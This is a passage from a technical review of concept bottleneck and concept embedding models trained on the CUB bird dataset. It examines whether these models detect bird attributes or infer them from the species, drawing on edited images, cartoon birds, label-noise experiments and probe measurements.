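The models don't behave like pure lookup predictors either. A lookup predictor that recognised the original species every time would never predict the new attribute or stop predicting the original one, yet the independent CBM did each in roughly half the images. Bader and colleagues call their results strong evidence that models infer attributes from the predicted class. The results are strong evidence that the models don't detect attributes reliably, but weaker evidence that lookup is the reason.

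The two models with the highest concept accuracy on CUB have the lowest values of $D$. The CEM has the highest $D$, although its concept accuracy is only 81.3%. However, marking every attribute as absent would score about 79% on CUB, so this CEM did little better than that and may not be representative of a well-trained one.

The two CBMs trained on per-image labels also often missed the new attribute. Majority voting can't be the only cause, since it wasn't used to produce their labels. Their $D$ values are 6 and 14 points higher than the corresponding class-level models', which suggests that class-level labels make the problem somewhat worse.

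Bader and colleagues also trained four CBMs on labels weighted by the workers' certainty. These models predicted the new attribute in only 6% to 13% of cases and dropped the original in 92% to 94%, so they mostly predicted "absent". The paper's text describes the labels for one of the four (11.2% and 91.6%) as class-level, but the table lists them as per-image. The other three show the same pattern, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

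### The blue jay and its row of the table

*SUB* opens with the example of a blue jay with a yellow crown. The CBM predicts a blue crown, and all its other predictions also match the blue jay's row of the species table. Bader and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on the attribute list of the most similar training species.

A lookup predictor would do the same, but this is only one picture, and the paper doesn't report how often the predictions match a whole row. A yellow crown isn't among the 32 attributes in the final benchmark. A model that detects every attribute except crown colour would also produce the blue jay's row for this picture, because only the crown colour has changed.

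The number of other predictions that change would help show whether a model detects attributes or infers them from the species, while a count of complete matches would not be enough to tell. If a model changes its crown prediction from blue to yellow and also changes its predictions for the wings and tail, it has probably recognised another species, because a model that detects crown colour would change only the crown prediction.

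### Is it the synthetic images?

The models learned from photographs, so they might fail on generated pictures for reasons unrelated to the edit. The easiest check would be to test them on unedited generated birds, but *SUB* doesn't report such a test. The choice of species provides some reassurance, because a classifier trained on CUB correctly identified all 20 unedited images of each of the 33 species. At least one network trained on photographs can therefore recognize FLUX's birds reliably.

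The edits sometimes changed more than one attribute. The volunteers also judged whether each bird still looked like the intended species. They said yes for more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species, but for more than 90% of the images for only 10 species. A change in apparent species matters little when testing a detector, as long as the new attribute is visible, but it matters more when testing a lookup predictor. If a western grebe edited to have a spotted breast looks like a brown thrasher, a lookup predictor would correctly predict the spots by misclassifying the bird.

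*What You See Is What You Certify* repeats the test with a control. It compares the score for the new value (a white crown, for example) with the score for the value typical of the species (a blue crown), and counts the model as following the edit if the new value scores higher. Comparing two scores, rather than checking whether one is above one half, avoids the problem of models that mostly predict "absent". The control makes the same comparison on real photographs of the species, where the typical value should usually score higher.

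| Model | New value scores higher on edited birds | Same comparison on real photographs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole bird | 44.4% | 15.8% | 28.6 |
| Separate network for each region | 55.9% | 13.9% | 42.0 |
| APN-lite | 60.1% | 31.6% | 28.5 |

APN-lite is a simplified version of a model that learns a typical visual pattern for each attribute. Its predictions match the edits most often, but it also predicts the wrong value on nearly a third of the real photographs. When these errors are subtracted, it responds to the edits no more than the network that uses the whole bird.

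All three models respond to the edits to some extent, which is further evidence that they don't just recognise the original species and look up its attributes. But the network that reads the whole bird still favours the typical value in more than half of the edited images. These networks were trained on the percentages in CUB's species table. Training on the workers' answers instead raised the share of edits followed from 44.4% to 52.3% for the whole-bird network and from 55.9% to 62.8% for the separate networks.

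Separating the regions helped with most of the body but not with the head. The separate networks' predictions followed 71.9% of edits outside the head, compared with 52.5% for the whole-bird network, but both followed only about 33% of edits to the head. The head network predicts 112 attributes from a single crop, so it can still use the bill or the face to infer the colour of the crown. (These are all the head attributes in the original list, not the 112 attributes that most concept models use.) Dividing the head into five smaller regions raised the share of head edits followed from 33.2% to 42.0%.

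Eye colour remained the exception. The head network followed 0.3% of changes to it, and a network given only the eye followed 1.7%. Cues from elsewhere on the head can't fully explain this, since they were mostly missing from the smaller crop. Most CUB species also have nearly the same typical eye colour. Black is the only eye colour the usual filter keeps, so training includes few examples of any other.

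### Vision-language models

Models trained without CUB's attribute labels have a similar problem. *SUB* tested six versions of CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which were trained on large collections of captioned images and can measure how well a picture matches a short text. Many newer concept models use such networks. For each edited bird, each model chose among all the options for the attribute, such as every crown colour, plus "none".

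The models chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models chose the original attribute, which was no longer in the picture, in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times the rate expected from guessing. These figures aren't comparable with the results for CBMs, which made a yes-or-no prediction for each attribute.

Class-level labels can't have caused these mistakes, because the models never trained on them. But captions may have a similar effect. A model that has learned from many pictures of blue jays with blue crowns may associate the name, and everything else about the bird, with that colour.

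These results date from 2025 and cover models that match pictures with captions. More recent models that can hold a conversation about a picture also make mistakes when an object doesn't look as expected. *SABRE* (2026), a benchmark from August 2026, includes pictures of objects with an unusual number of parts, and the models it tested answered 14% to 26% of the questions about these pictures correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3% on the whole set of misleading pictures, compared with 60.3% to 90.0% on five existing benchmarks. *SABRE* selected pictures that were likely to mislead models, so these scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The questions also required exact counting, which is harder than naming the colour of a crown.

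### Cartoon birds with known parts

FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated cartoon birds, has neither the noisy labels of CUB nor the imperfect edits of *SUB*. Every bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. Each part comes in several variants, and each of the 50 classes is a fixed combination of them. The software that draws a bird also records which variants it used.

*What You See Is What You Certify* trained models on 40 of the classes and tested them on the other 10, then repeated this with three different selections. Every variant in the test birds also appeared in training, but never in the same combination. As in most work on CUB, the joint CBM's training labels came from the class.

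This CBM identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy on familiar classes. On new combinations, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. Networks given one part at a time identified the parts with 98% to 99.6% accuracy, so the parts were no harder to see.

In one case, a new class differed from a familiar class only in its wings. The CBM predicted the wings that had appeared with the bird's beak in training, so the parts it predicted matched the familiar class. On 46% of the birds from new classes, the CBM's confident predictions matched exactly one of the 50 classes, and that class was wrong in 93% of those cases. After the researchers retrained the model, all but seven of its 2,805 wrong matches were to classes from the training set.

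The researchers also tested whether the model infers one part from another. For example, they used pictures in which the beak usually goes with a different tail from the one shown, and measured how often the model predicted that other tail. Covering the beak made this mistake less common. Across all pairs of parts, covering one part reduced such mistakes by an average of 5.5 percentage points, with no reduction for the networks that saw one part at a time. The effect of any single part is therefore small compared with the fall in accuracy on new combinations. The CBM may combine clues from several parts, or it may read parts less well in unfamiliar combinations.

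Changing the labels helped here too, but only partly. The share of wrong matches fell from 93% to 60% when the researchers trained the CBM only on parts visible in each picture and ignored its predictions for parts that a separate network could not find.

The failure is easier to see in FunnyBirds, but the results don't carry over directly to CUB. FunnyBirds has only 40 training classes, so a network trains on few combinations of parts and can easily memorise them. In CUB, a typical attribute appears in about 40 species, alongside many different attributes.

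### Attributes that usually appear together

A model can fail these tests without recognising the species. If nearly every bird with a blue forehead also has a blue crown, the model can learn to detect one and predict both. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found 119 pairs with a correlation above 0.6 among the usual 112 attributes, including blue forehead with blue crown and yellow belly with yellow underparts.

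For each pair of attributes, they split the test photographs into those where the bird had both attributes or neither and those where it had exactly one. A model that detects each attribute separately should do about equally well on both groups. When the two attributes were strongly correlated, the CBM's concept predictor did worse on birds with exactly one of them. When the two rarely occur together, such as small and medium size, it did worse on birds with both or neither.

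This test uses ordinary photographs, so it avoids the problems of synthetic images, but it can't show whether the model infers attributes from each other or from the species. Heidemann and colleagues followed the training set-up of Koh and colleagues, in which the labels depend on the species. A lookup predictor that recognised every species would get both groups right. One that sometimes confused similar species could show the same gap as their model, because it might mistake a bird with only a yellow belly for a relative that is yellow all over. The gap therefore shows only that the model doesn't detect the attributes independently.

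To study correlation in data without species, Heidemann and colleagues generated scenes containing two to four 3D shapes and trained a network to predict which shapes were present. In one set of scenes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together. On new scenes where they appeared independently, the network recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy but the icosphere with only 43.1%. It had learned to detect the torus and used it to predict the icosphere.

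With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere dropped only when the correlation reached about 0.9, but with less training data it dropped at lower correlations. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so weaker correlations may matter there too. An attribute of a bird is also related to many others, which together may predict it better than any single one does.

Removing part of a picture can show which clue a model uses. In one example from Heidemann and colleagues, a network had to recognise the digits 1 and 2 on German traffic signs. Erasing the 1 hardly changed either prediction, but erasing the 2 changed both. Similarly, a model still predicted a black bill after they removed the bill from a photograph of a bird.

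To address the problem, they trained a separate network for each attribute and gave more weight to pictures with only one attribute of a correlated pair. They describe the first results as promising. Bader and colleagues also tested separate networks on CUB, but theirs marked almost no attributes as present. Their description doesn't mention the extra weighting, so this result is weak evidence about the full method.

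### When only the background changes

The background-swap experiment described earlier, which Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds, changes the surroundings but not the bird. A model that relies on the background to name the species should misidentify many birds. If it also infers attributes from the species, it should get those wrong too.

The bottleneck models predicted the wrong species about half the time, but their attribute error rose only from about 3% to about 7%, or from roughly 3.5 to 8 wrong attributes per bird.

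How surprising this is depends on which species the models confused. Each test bird was shown on a background that had appeared in training with another species, chosen at random. A model misled by the background would name that species, even if the two birds look nothing alike. If a fifth of each species' labels are "present", two unrelated species differ on about 36 of the 112 attributes.

On ordinary photographs, the joint CBM misidentifies 19.9% of the birds, and on TravelingBirds it misidentifies 48.2%. Suppose that the background caused all of the additional 28.3 points, and that each of these mistakes led to an unrelated species. A lookup on the model's species predictions would then add

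$$0.283 \times \frac{36}{112} = 9.1\%$$

to the usual attribute error of about 3%, for a total of 12%. The model's actual error was 6.9%. The same calculation for the ordinary classifier, which named the wrong species for 63% of the birds, gives about 18%, if the species it confuses on ordinary photographs differ on 20 attributes.

This is only partial evidence against a pure lookup. Some of the additional mistakes may have other causes, such as the rough edges of a bird pasted onto a new background, and these could shift predictions to similar-looking species. The species prediction is also a poor guide to what the concept predictor has recognised, because a few wrong attributes can change the predicted species. Most importantly, the bird is intact, so the experiment can't show whether a model infers the colour of the tail from the head.

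## What happens when models are trained and scored on the labels of each photograph?

Replacing the species-wide labels with the workers' own answers lowers every score. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM on each kind of label, for the same 112 attributes, and scored each model on the kind it had trained on:

| Model | Labels | Concept accuracy | AUC | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
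| CBM | Class-level | 94.8% | 0.89 | 72.6% |
| CEM | Class-level | 94.9% | 0.90 | 76.9% |
| CBM | Per-image | 80.2% | 0.64 | 58.2% |
| CEM | Per-image | 79.8% | 0.67 | 67.5% |

With per-image labels, a model that recognises the species is no longer guaranteed perfect concept accuracy. The workers' mistakes also lower the score, because a model can't tell from the photograph when a worker wasn't paying attention.

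Species accuracy falls by 14 points for the CBM and 9 for the CEM. A classifier given only the workers' answers identifies at most 37.5% of the birds correctly. Both models still do much better than that, so they must get information about the species from somewhere else.

### How much of the 80% comes from predicting "absent"

In the earlier example of 1,000 image-attribute pairs, the species table lists 200 as present, but the workers marked 252. A model that marks nothing would match the workers on about 75% of pairs, so the CBM and CEM are only about five points better. They avoid roughly a fifth of that model's mistakes, compared with about three quarters with class-level labels.

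An accuracy score can mislead without a baseline, as a study of pain in sheep shows. The model in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) identified the state of parts of a sheep's face with 80.1% accuracy, while a constant answer would have scored 86.9%. The constant answer misses every sign of pain, however, and it scored only 0.429 on balanced recall, which gives rare states as much weight as common ones. The model scored 0.563.

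AUC avoids this problem because a model can't raise it by predicting "absent" more often. The CBM's AUC of 0.64 is only modestly above the 0.5 expected from uninformative scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) recommends AUC for rare attributes, and it computes AUC separately for each attribute before averaging over all attributes. If the attributes were pooled into a single AUC, a model could raise it by scoring common attributes higher than rare ones, whatever the photograph shows.

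Concept accuracy and AUC can lead to very different judgments of the same model. The audit's patch model bases each attribute score on one small patch of the photograph. When trained on per-image labels, it had a concept accuracy of 74.8%, about the same as marking no attributes as present, but its AUC of 0.70 was higher than that of the CBM or the CEM.

### What a perfect detector and a perfect lookup would score

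Even a perfect detector would not get a perfect score against the workers' answers. Suppose workers are wrong at random on the same share of all pairs and mark 25.2% of attributes as present, as in the example. For yes-or-no predictions, AUC is the average of the share of marked attributes that the detector also marks and the share of unmarked attributes that it also leaves unmarked.

| Assumed error rate of workers | Detector's accuracy | Detector's AUC |
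|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.83 |
| 14.5% | 85.5% | 0.74 |

The last row uses the highest error rate that fits the audit's figures if mistakes are equally likely on every pair. The CBM and CEM score below even that row on both measures, so such uniform noise can explain much of their low scores but not all, although real mistakes are less evenly spread.

A lookup predictor that always names the right species and outputs that species' voted labels would match the workers' labels on 82% of pairs, the rate at which the two sets of labels agree. Its AUC would be about 0.73. The predictor would beat the CBM and CEM on the labels they were trained on, even though it ignores all variation between birds of the same species.

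Scoring on per-image labels limits how well a species lookup can do, but doesn't necessarily expose one. The voted labels are the best fixed list for each species, so no other list can score more than 82% on the same photographs. A model that clearly exceeds 82% must use something that differs between photographs of the same species, which might be the attribute itself or a related clue, such as other signs of the bird's sex. None of the audit's models reaches this level.

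### Training on one kind of label and scoring on the other

In an appendix, Saralajew and colleagues also scored each model on the labels it had not trained on. (The matched scores for the CBM differ by 0.2 points from those in the first table.)

| Model | Trained on | Scored on class-level | Scored on per-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CEM | Class-level | 94.9% | 81.2% |
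| Patch model | Class-level | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| CBM | Per-image | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| CEM | Per-image | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| Patch model | Per-image | 77.7% | 74.8% |

Models trained on class-level labels match the workers' answers slightly better than models trained on those answers do. Their accuracy is 81%, close to the 82% that a perfect lookup would get.

The models trained on per-image labels score higher on class-level labels than on per-image labels, by about four points for the CBM and CEM. Saralajew and colleagues take this as support for training on per-image labels, since the models still recover most of the information in the class-level labels.

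The rise may mean less than that. Class-level labels contain fewer "present" values, so a model that marks every attribute absent would gain about five points from the same switch. The CBM avoids about a fifth of that model's mistakes on both sets of labels.

The exact change depends on what the model predicts where the two labels disagree. Let $u$ be the share of attributes marked only by the worker that the model predicts as present, and $v$ the same share for attributes found only in the species table. Using the audit's figures for the direction of disagreements, the change in accuracy is

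$$0.116\,(1 - 2u) + 0.064\,(2v - 1).$$

The model's accuracy rises by about 4 points if it marks 10% of each group ($u = v = 0.1$), and by about the same amount if it strongly favors what is typical of the species ($u = 0.30$, $v = 0.46$). The cross-scores are therefore consistent with both a model that treats the two groups alike and one that relies heavily on the species.

### Averaging out mistakes or learning the typical bird

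If the rise reflects something the models learned, it has two possible explanations. One is that training averages out the workers' mistakes. A network trained on hundreds of black wings, most of them correctly marked, learns what a black wing looks like despite the occasional wrong label. It would then match the voted labels better than any single worker does, because the vote also removes many of those mistakes.

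The other explanation is that the network learns what is typical of each species. In the earlier example, black crowns were marked on 58% of a species' photographs. A network that recognises the species but ignores the crown does best by giving every bird of that species a score of 0.58. Rounding that score to "present" gives them all the majority-vote label, even though the network was never trained on voted labels.

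The two explanations lead to different predictions for the brown-crowned females of that species. A network that has learned to recognise crown colours will give them a lower score for "black crown" than it gives the males, while one that has learned only the species will give both sexes the same score. A researcher could test this by calculating AUC separately within each species, where a network that has learned only the species would get 0.5. The workers' mistakes would also pull a good detector's AUC towards 0.5, so a clear answer needs more careful labels for at least some photographs. The appendix reports only accuracy across all species combined.

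The earlier location results give some support to the first explanation, since the patch model relied less on the head when it was trained on per-image labels. But it still located tail and leg attributes poorly, so per-image labels probably reduce the use of species clues without ending it.

### "Substantially consistent" and structurally mismatched

In the appendix, Saralajew and colleagues conclude from the cross-scores that the two sets of labels are "substantially consistent", but in the main text they describe the 18% disagreement between the two sets as a structural mismatch.

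Both descriptions are defensible, because the labels are clearly related but far from interchangeable. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce, makes this easier to see. If the species table marks 20% of pairs as present and the workers mark 25.2%, unrelated labels would still agree on about 65% of pairs. The observed agreement is 82%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.49.$$

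Agreement between the two sets of labels is about half of what is possible beyond chance, so a model trained on one set can do better than chance on the other. This level of agreement doesn't support the appendix's further claim that results under the two kinds of label are directly comparable, especially since a model that marks no attributes as present scores five points higher on one set than on the other.

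### Using the workers' certainty

Per-image labels might work better if uncertain ones counted less in training. For the patch model, Saralajew and colleagues multiplied each label's contribution to the training loss by 0.1 for "not visible", 0.4 for "guessing", 0.75 for "probably" and 1 for "definitely". The patch model also differs from the CBM and CEM in its network and cropping, so we can't attribute its higher AUC to the weights alone.

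Collins and colleagues instead turned the certainty ratings into probabilities, which requires two decisions that the data can't settle. One is which probability to assign to "probably", since nobody knows what a worker meant by it. Their choice of value sometimes dramatically changed how corrections affected a CEM.

Second, the rating applies to a whole question, not to each option. Suppose a worker marks a belly as brown and chooses "probably", which the researcher reads as 70%. If the doubt applies to every option, brown gets 0.7 and each of the other 14 colours gets 0.3, so the expected number of belly colours is almost five. If the worker was unsure only between brown and buff, the other 13 should stay at zero. Collins and colleagues found that spreading the doubt over all the options can make corrections considerably less useful.

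They also averaged these probabilities over each species, producing a softer version of the class-level labels. Training on the averages helped models handle uncertain answers about single photographs. Corrections also worked much better when they came from the species averages rather than from individual workers. That could be because averaging removes mistakes, or because the averages reveal the species.

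### CUB-S

To avoid guessing what workers meant, Collins and colleagues collected probabilities directly in the second round of labeling described earlier, and called the result CUB-S. For each of the 28 questions, participants selected the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to set the probability of each. The 89 participants gave 4,984 answers.

CUB-S lets a person record that a hidden tail is probably, but not certainly, notched, which the original form had no good way to do. But the probabilities also have problems. The most common values were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started. Many participants also gave the options for a single question probabilities that added up to more than 100%. That can be reasonable for a wing with two colours, but Collins and colleagues think overconfidence also played a part.

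Correcting a CEM with these answers fixed some wrong species predictions but made some right ones wrong, so a real person's honest answer can make the model's prediction worse. Training on softened labels recovered part of the lost accuracy.

CUB-S can't replace the original labels, though, because it covers at most 178 of the 5,794 test photographs and none of the training photographs. Only one person described most of them, so we can't use it to measure how often workers are wrong either.

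### Adding artificial noise

Another group of studies starts from labels that it treats as clean and damages them on purpose. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each attribute label in the training data with a fixed probability. With no flips, their independent CBM had a concept accuracy of 96.5% and named 74.3% of the species correctly. With 40% of the labels flipped, it named only 4.0%. Their paper leads with this result, but the collapse depends on how the model is trained:

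| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, independent | Species accuracy, independent | Concept accuracy, joint | Species accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

The joint model has a concept accuracy of 40%, far below the score for marking every attribute absent, yet it identifies the species correctly in half the photographs. The independent model gets 85% of the attributes right but almost never identifies the species. A version of the model with a smaller network, ResNet-18, had a concept accuracy of 81.3% and a species accuracy of 0.9%, barely better than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species.

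Park and colleagues trace most of the damage to a "susceptible" group of about 23% of the attributes. With 40% of labels flipped, the independent model predicted 39.6% of this group correctly and 98.6% of the rest. They suggest that the susceptible attributes are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that these are mostly the attributes that the species has, which make up about a fifth of the list. A model that has learned little and mostly predicts "absent" would also get most of these wrong and most of the rest right.

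### What counts as clean

The clean labels in this experiment are almost certainly the majority-voted ones. Park and colleagues follow the set-up of Koh and colleagues with 112 attributes, and correcting every attribute raises their model's species accuracy to 99.8%. This is possible only if the attributes identify the species almost perfectly. The workers' own answers identify the species much less accurately, as the 37.5% figure shows.

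The experiment therefore measures the effect of training labels that differ from the species table, not from what the photographs show. The table already differs from the workers' answers on 18% of pairs, so about 18% of random flips would make a label match the worker's answer, but the experiment counts those flips as damage too.

Majority voting can also undo random flips in a way that it can't undo real differences between birds or disagreements over colour names. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random in a species with 30 training photographs, a new majority vote would get an attribute wrong about once in 4,000 cases. With 40% flipped, it would still restore between 82% and 90% of the table, depending on how it treats ties.

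A rough comparison suggests that real disagreements between workers and the table lower species accuracy more than random flips do. With 20% random flips, the joint CBM of Park and colleagues still had a species accuracy of 69.2%. The audit's joint CBM, trained on workers' answers that differ from the table on 18% of pairs, had an accuracy of 58.2%. The networks and training settings differ, so the gap may have other causes.

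The independent model's results do show that training can average out mistakes in the labels. After training on labels with 20% flipped, it matched the original labels on 91.6% of pairs, well above the 80% accuracy of its training data. But the original labels are the same for every bird of a species, so the model could average out the mistakes by recognising the species.

In one of their smaller experiments, they had ChatGPT fill in the attributes of each species, and its answers had a similarity of only 21.8% to the usual labels. A CBM trained on these answers still named 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the usual labels. The content of the table may therefore matter little for naming species. As long as each species has its own consistent row, a model can use the row as a code for the species, even if many of its attributes are wrong.

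In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also start from the 112 labels of Koh and colleagues, and acknowledge that the photographs in CUB may not match them. During training, the model samples its own guess at the attributes, and their method treats the dataset's label as preferable to the guess, but not necessarily correct. When the guess matches the label, the model doesn't change, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels.

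In one test, the noise depended on the workers' certainty: 10% of labels rated 4 were flipped, 20% of those rated 3, and so on. An ordinary CEM's species accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.4%, and its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.83. With the new method, a CEM's species accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.7%, and its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.85. An ordinary CBM lost only 2 points of species accuracy, and one trained with the new method lost less than 1.

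The certainty ratings used to set this noise describe the workers' answers, but the labels come from the vote, so the noise is less realistic than it looks. If a worker is definitely sure that a female's crown is brown, the vote may still give her the label "black crown". The test keeps that wrong label 90% of the time. In the other 10%, it flips the label, which corrects it, but counts the change as noise.

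Park and colleagues also improved their scores, with a training method that favours solutions that change little when the network's weights change slightly. With 20% of labels flipped, concept accuracy rose by 0.9 points and species accuracy by 3.9. Gains like these show that a model can recover more of the species table from damaged copies of it. To test whether such methods help with real labeling mistakes, researchers would have to train models on the workers' original answers and score them on careful descriptions of the same photographs.

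## How does information about the species get into the attribute scores?

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues found that a classifier given only the workers' answers about a photograph identifies the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time. The CBM and CEM they trained on class-level labels are also supposed to identify the bird from its attributes, but they are correct 73% and 77% of the time. The extra information about the species could be in the attribute scores themselves or, in a CEM, in the vectors that accompany them. They found some of it in the CEM's vectors and much more in the scores of both models.

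### What the attributes alone can identify

To get the 37.5%, Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' 112 yes-or-no answers: a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The neural network did slightly better than the other two. The results were considerably worse when they kept only the "definitely" answers, so the uncertain answers also contain useful information.

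The figure is a reference point, not an upper limit. A model that detected attributes more reliably than the workers did would give its class predictor better information. A yes-or-no answer also loses detail that a score between 0 and 1 can keep, such as which of two brown-winged species is darker. The classifiers had only about 24 training photographs per species, so a better rule for combining the workers' answers may exist.

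The gap is still too large to ignore. It also remains when the models train on the workers' answers.

Class-level attributes can't provide this kind of reference. Each species has a different combination of attributes, so a classifier could identify every bird's species by learning the 200 combinations. A score of 100% would show only that the combinations are all different.

### What a probe can read from the scores

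To find out how much a model's scores reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues froze the model, collected its 112 scores for each photograph and trained a linear probe to predict the species from them. If the model itself names more species correctly than the probe does, its predictions may rely on something other than the scores. They call this difference the bypass gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = \text{model's own species accuracy} - \text{species accuracy of the probe}.$$

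They fitted a second probe after rounding every score to 0 or 1.

| Model | Training labels | Own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM's bypass gap is 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with per-image labels. A probe on the vectors its class predictor receives reached 75.0% and 68.6% accuracy, respectively, close to the CEM's own. The vectors therefore contain information about the species that a user can't see in the scores.

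The CBM has a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels, which is odd because its class predictor receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the CBM may depend partly on other pathways, but they also point out that the class predictor was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe was trained later. The difference in training is the more likely explanation, since a CBM has no other pathway. A probe may therefore miss a few points even where nothing bypasses the scores, so the CEM's gap of 7.2 points could be somewhat too high. The 5.3-point difference between the CEM's two probes is a safer estimate, because both probes were trained later.

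Either way, the bypass is the smaller part of what needs explaining. With class-level labels, the species can be identified from the scores alone about 70% of the time, nearly twice the reference figure.

### Shrinking what the model can see

Saralajew and colleagues next investigated where the species information in the scores comes from. They trained versions of their patch model that differ in how much of the photograph each score can use. They trained every version on class-level attributes without species labels, then used a probe to measure how well the scores identify the species.

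The restriction comes from BagNet, a network that Brendel and Bethge (2019) built from the standard ResNet-50 in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. An ordinary network repeatedly combines neighbouring positions, so its later layers draw on most of the picture. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the filters that do this with filters that use one position at a time. Each output then depends on a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The largest of these patches covers about 2% of the area of a picture 224 pixels wide.

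| What each score can use | Concept accuracy | Wrong attributes per bird | AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 95.8% | 4.7 | 0.93 | 72% |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 10.8 | 0.83 | 43% |
| 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 17.9 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 26.7 | 0.74 | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the whole-picture scores comes from beyond a local patch. That fits the results for the two smaller patch sizes but is too strong for the 33-pixel model, which loses 29 of the 72 points.

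Seeing beyond a small patch can also help a model detect attributes without identifying the species. A small patch can't show a bird's size, the shape of its wing or a pattern that extends over its back. It may not show which part it belongs to, since black feathers on a wing can look much like black feathers on a tail. A model limited to small patches would therefore lose accuracy even if it didn't infer attributes from the species. The 33-pixel model gets about six more attributes wrong per bird than the whole-picture model. Since 30 of the 112 attributes describe something other than colour, the loss of visual evidence for the attributes could account for all six.

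Attribute mistakes also make the species harder to identify, whatever caused the mistakes. With class-level labels, perfect attribute scores would identify every species, and each wrong attribute makes the scores match the correct species' labels less closely. The two falling columns in the table therefore partly measure the same thing.

Changing the patch size also changes the network. On ImageNet, Brendel and Bethge's networks had the right category among their top five guesses 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. A weaker network would probably do worse on birds even if species clues played no part. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may change more than how much of the image it sees, and they don't treat the comparison across patch sizes as an exact breakdown of the causes.

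Comparing models that predict attributes about equally well avoids part of this problem. In another version of the whole-picture model, all the attributes share one set of features instead of each having its own. Its AUC is 0.84, close to the 33-pixel model's 0.83, but a probe on its scores predicts species with 65% accuracy, compared with 43% for the 33-pixel model. Better attribute prediction, at least as measured by AUC, doesn't explain the 22-point difference.

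The contrast is larger among the models trained on per-image labels. The 33-pixel model has a higher AUC than the CBM or the CEM, but the probe's species accuracy is only 25% on its scores, compared with 57% on the CBM's and 52% on the CEM's. Scores can therefore contain more information about the species while matching the attribute labels less well. These models also differ in other ways, including the species training that the CBM and CEM received, so the difference in species accuracy can't be attributed to the view alone. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that a wide view adds species information beyond what better attribute detection would add, but they don't show how much of the drop from 72% to 43% the view explains.

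Limiting a model to small patches of the image also fails to keep out clues to the species. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, from patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph themselves holding their catch. In the location tests on CUB, the 33-pixel model often used the head to predict attributes of the body.

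For this reason, the closeness of 43% to the reference figure of 37.5% is weak evidence that the main routes for extra information are closed, though Saralajew and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. Two sets of scores can identify the species equally often for different reasons. The version trained on per-image labels, which relied less on the head, reached only 25%.

### Training on the species as well

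Joint training directly pushes information about the species into the attribute scores, because errors in predicting the species also update the concept predictor. If a higher score for "striped wing" helps to separate two sparrow species, training can raise that score for one of them whether or not its wing is striped.

Saralajew and colleagues added this kind of training to the 33-pixel model. The probe's species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, lower than a model would get by marking every attribute absent. AUC also fell, from 0.83 to 0.72, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the drop in concept accuracy.

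Joint training doesn't always lower concept accuracy this much. The audit's ordinary CBM was also trained jointly and kept a concept accuracy of 94.8%. A model limited to small patches may have fewer ways to predict both the attributes and the species well, and the result also depends on how much weight the attributes get in training.

Margeloiu and colleagues found the same effect on the knee x-rays, where the labels vary within a grade. For each of the ten findings, such as one kind of bone spur, they trained models with only that finding in the bottleneck. Predicting the grade from the finding's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80. With joint training, predicting it from the model's score for that finding gave an error of 0.44 to 0.50. The score must have contained information about the grade that the finding itself doesn't provide. This effect can therefore occur without class-level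 labels.

Species information can also get into the scores without joint training. The whole-picture model in the table above was never trained on species labels, but the species of 72% of the birds could still be identified from its scores. Class-level attributes act as a kind of species label, because predicting all of them correctly is enough to identify the species.

Saralajew and colleagues also propose a route through the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers from which a standard CBM computes its scores. Each score is

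$$s_j = \lVert w_j \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_j,$$

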